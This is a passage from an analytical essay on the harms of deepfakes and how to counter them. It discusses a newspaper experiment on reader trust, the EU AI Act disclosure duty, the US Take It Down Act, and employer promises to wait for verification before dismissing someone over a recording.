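The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news by 0.1, including trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. (In slides from July 2026, Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.05.) But daily visits to the newspaper's website by readers who took the quiz rose by 2.5 per cent, relative to the other group, in the first three days. After five months, these readers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe, which means about a third fewer cancellations.

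The researchers' explanation is that readers value a source for its accuracy relative to the alternatives. If AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper less so than others, readers may trust that newspaper less than before and still need it more. Harris similarly argues that footage from trusted sources keeps its value.

Nearly all the participants in the experiment already paid for the newspaper, so it is unclear whether people without a source they trust would react in the same way. The effect may also depend on novelty. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no measurable effect on concern about misinformation. The newspaper also has to be good at checking pictures, which is not guaranteed. In March 2026 the German broadcaster DW admitted that it and other media had published AI-generated images of Iran supplied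 by a photo agency (Baig and Kietzmann 2026, *Fact check*).

The result is only mildly encouraging for the letting agent. Doubt may lead the clients to consult a reliable source, but newspapers are unlikely to investigate a video of a letting agent.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes took effect on schedule in August 2026. The delay the European Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned only the separate duty to add machine-readable marks. Professional users who publish a deepfake without disclosing that it is one risk a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Forgers who want to deceive are the least likely to comply. The disclosure duty has applied for only four months, which is too short to judge its effect.

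The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove copies, according to a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule. Hays Post reprinted the notice in *FTC* (2026).

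Quick removal can help even when every viewer knows the image is fake, and the victim does not have to show that anyone believed it. But the law covers only fakes realistic enough that a reasonable person could not tell them from authentic pictures, so it may not cover crude fakes, which can also humiliate someone.

The 48-hour deadline is quick for a legal remedy, but an image on social media can get most of its views before then. If it gets half of its remaining views each day, three-quarters of them come before the deadline. The Act does not cover email, so it would give little help to the student whose blackmailer threatens to send a fake nude to 50 contacts if the blackmailer used email. It would not have helped Eiswert or the letting agent either, because neither recording was intimate.

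There is little public information on enforcement. Newsroom America reported on 20 May 2026, the day after the duty began, that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The letters don't show how many platforms have since complied. In September the agency asked victims to report platforms that miss the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The number of reports and the time platforms take to respond would be the most useful data for judging the law.

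### Measures aimed at beliefs and consequences

Detectors, labels and removal rules all act on the recording. An employer could also try to change what people in the audience believe about one another, or what happens to the person shown.

| Measure | Harm it could reduce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Deception, and doubt about genuine recordings | Many tests of accuracy, few of what happens to the person shown |
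| Label | Deception | Platform audits and laboratory experiments |
| Removal within 48 hours | Deception, influence by known fakes and anticipated belief, but only for intimate images | Warning letters to a dozen websites |
| Public correction by a trusted body | Deception, anticipated belief and doubt | Experiments on what readers themselves believe |
| Employer's promise to wait for verification | Anticipated belief | Apparently untested |
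| Compensation | Financial loss, whatever the audience believes | Court awards, but apparently no test of its effect on employers |

Public correction has the most evidence behind it, notably Dan's experiment with a journalistic fact-check. The coordination models predict that public corrections work better than private ones, but this has not been confirmed.

Experience in the field suggests that, to succeed, a correction has to reach the people who saw the fake, and they have to trust whoever makes it. The *New York Times* could not meet the first condition, but a letting firm with 100 clients could. Mohamed says Sudanese readers often accuse fact-checkers of bias when a finding goes against their own side, and recommends using radio, television and community meetings as well as the internet. A broadcast has the further advantage that listeners know others are hearing it. Mohamed also recommends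 tiplines, such as the WhatsApp service that Brazil's election authority offered, which let people send in a suspicious message and receive a fact-check. Tiplines answer each person privately, so they lack this advantage of broadcasts.

An employer could promise in advance not to dismiss or suspend anyone over a recording until an independent examiner has verified it. Without such a promise, clients who see the agent keep the job may think the employer approves of what the video shows. The promise gives them a different explanation, which is that the employer is following a rule it adopted before anybody knew who would need it. If every letting firm in town made the same promise, clients would also have less reason to leave, because competitors would do the same.

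The promise has to be expensive to break. In the first letting example, the agent was worth $40,000 to the firm and the clients were worth $500,000, so the employer expected to gain by dismissing the agent if it thought the chance of the clients leaving was above 8 per cent. If breaking the promise cost the firm $100,000, that threshold would rise to 28 per cent, and an employer who thought the chance was 20 per cent would keep the agent.

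If the recording is genuine, such a promise leaves tenants dealing with an abusive agent while the examiner works, unless the employer moves the agent to other duties on full pay. The promise should also cover what happens if the examiner cannot reach a conclusion. Given the current error rates for video, a score from a single detection program should not count as verification.

Compensation would help the agent pay the rent, but its effect on the employer depends on who pays. If the employer must pay a dismissed agent who turns out to be innocent, dismissal costs more and is therefore less likely. If a public fund or an insurer pays, the employer may dismiss agents more readily, knowing that they will not suffer financially. A fund would avoid this problem if it later recovered the money from the employer.

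Deposit guarantees, which governments have long used against bank runs, work in a similar way by making other customers' beliefs matter less. For fakes that target individuals, researchers could run a first test cheaply by asking people to imagine being clients of a firm that has kept an agent after a fake video, and telling only half of them that the firm had promised in advance to wait for verification. If the promise works as intended, fewer people in that half would think that the firm approved of the agent's supposed behaviour, and fewer would expect other clients to leave.
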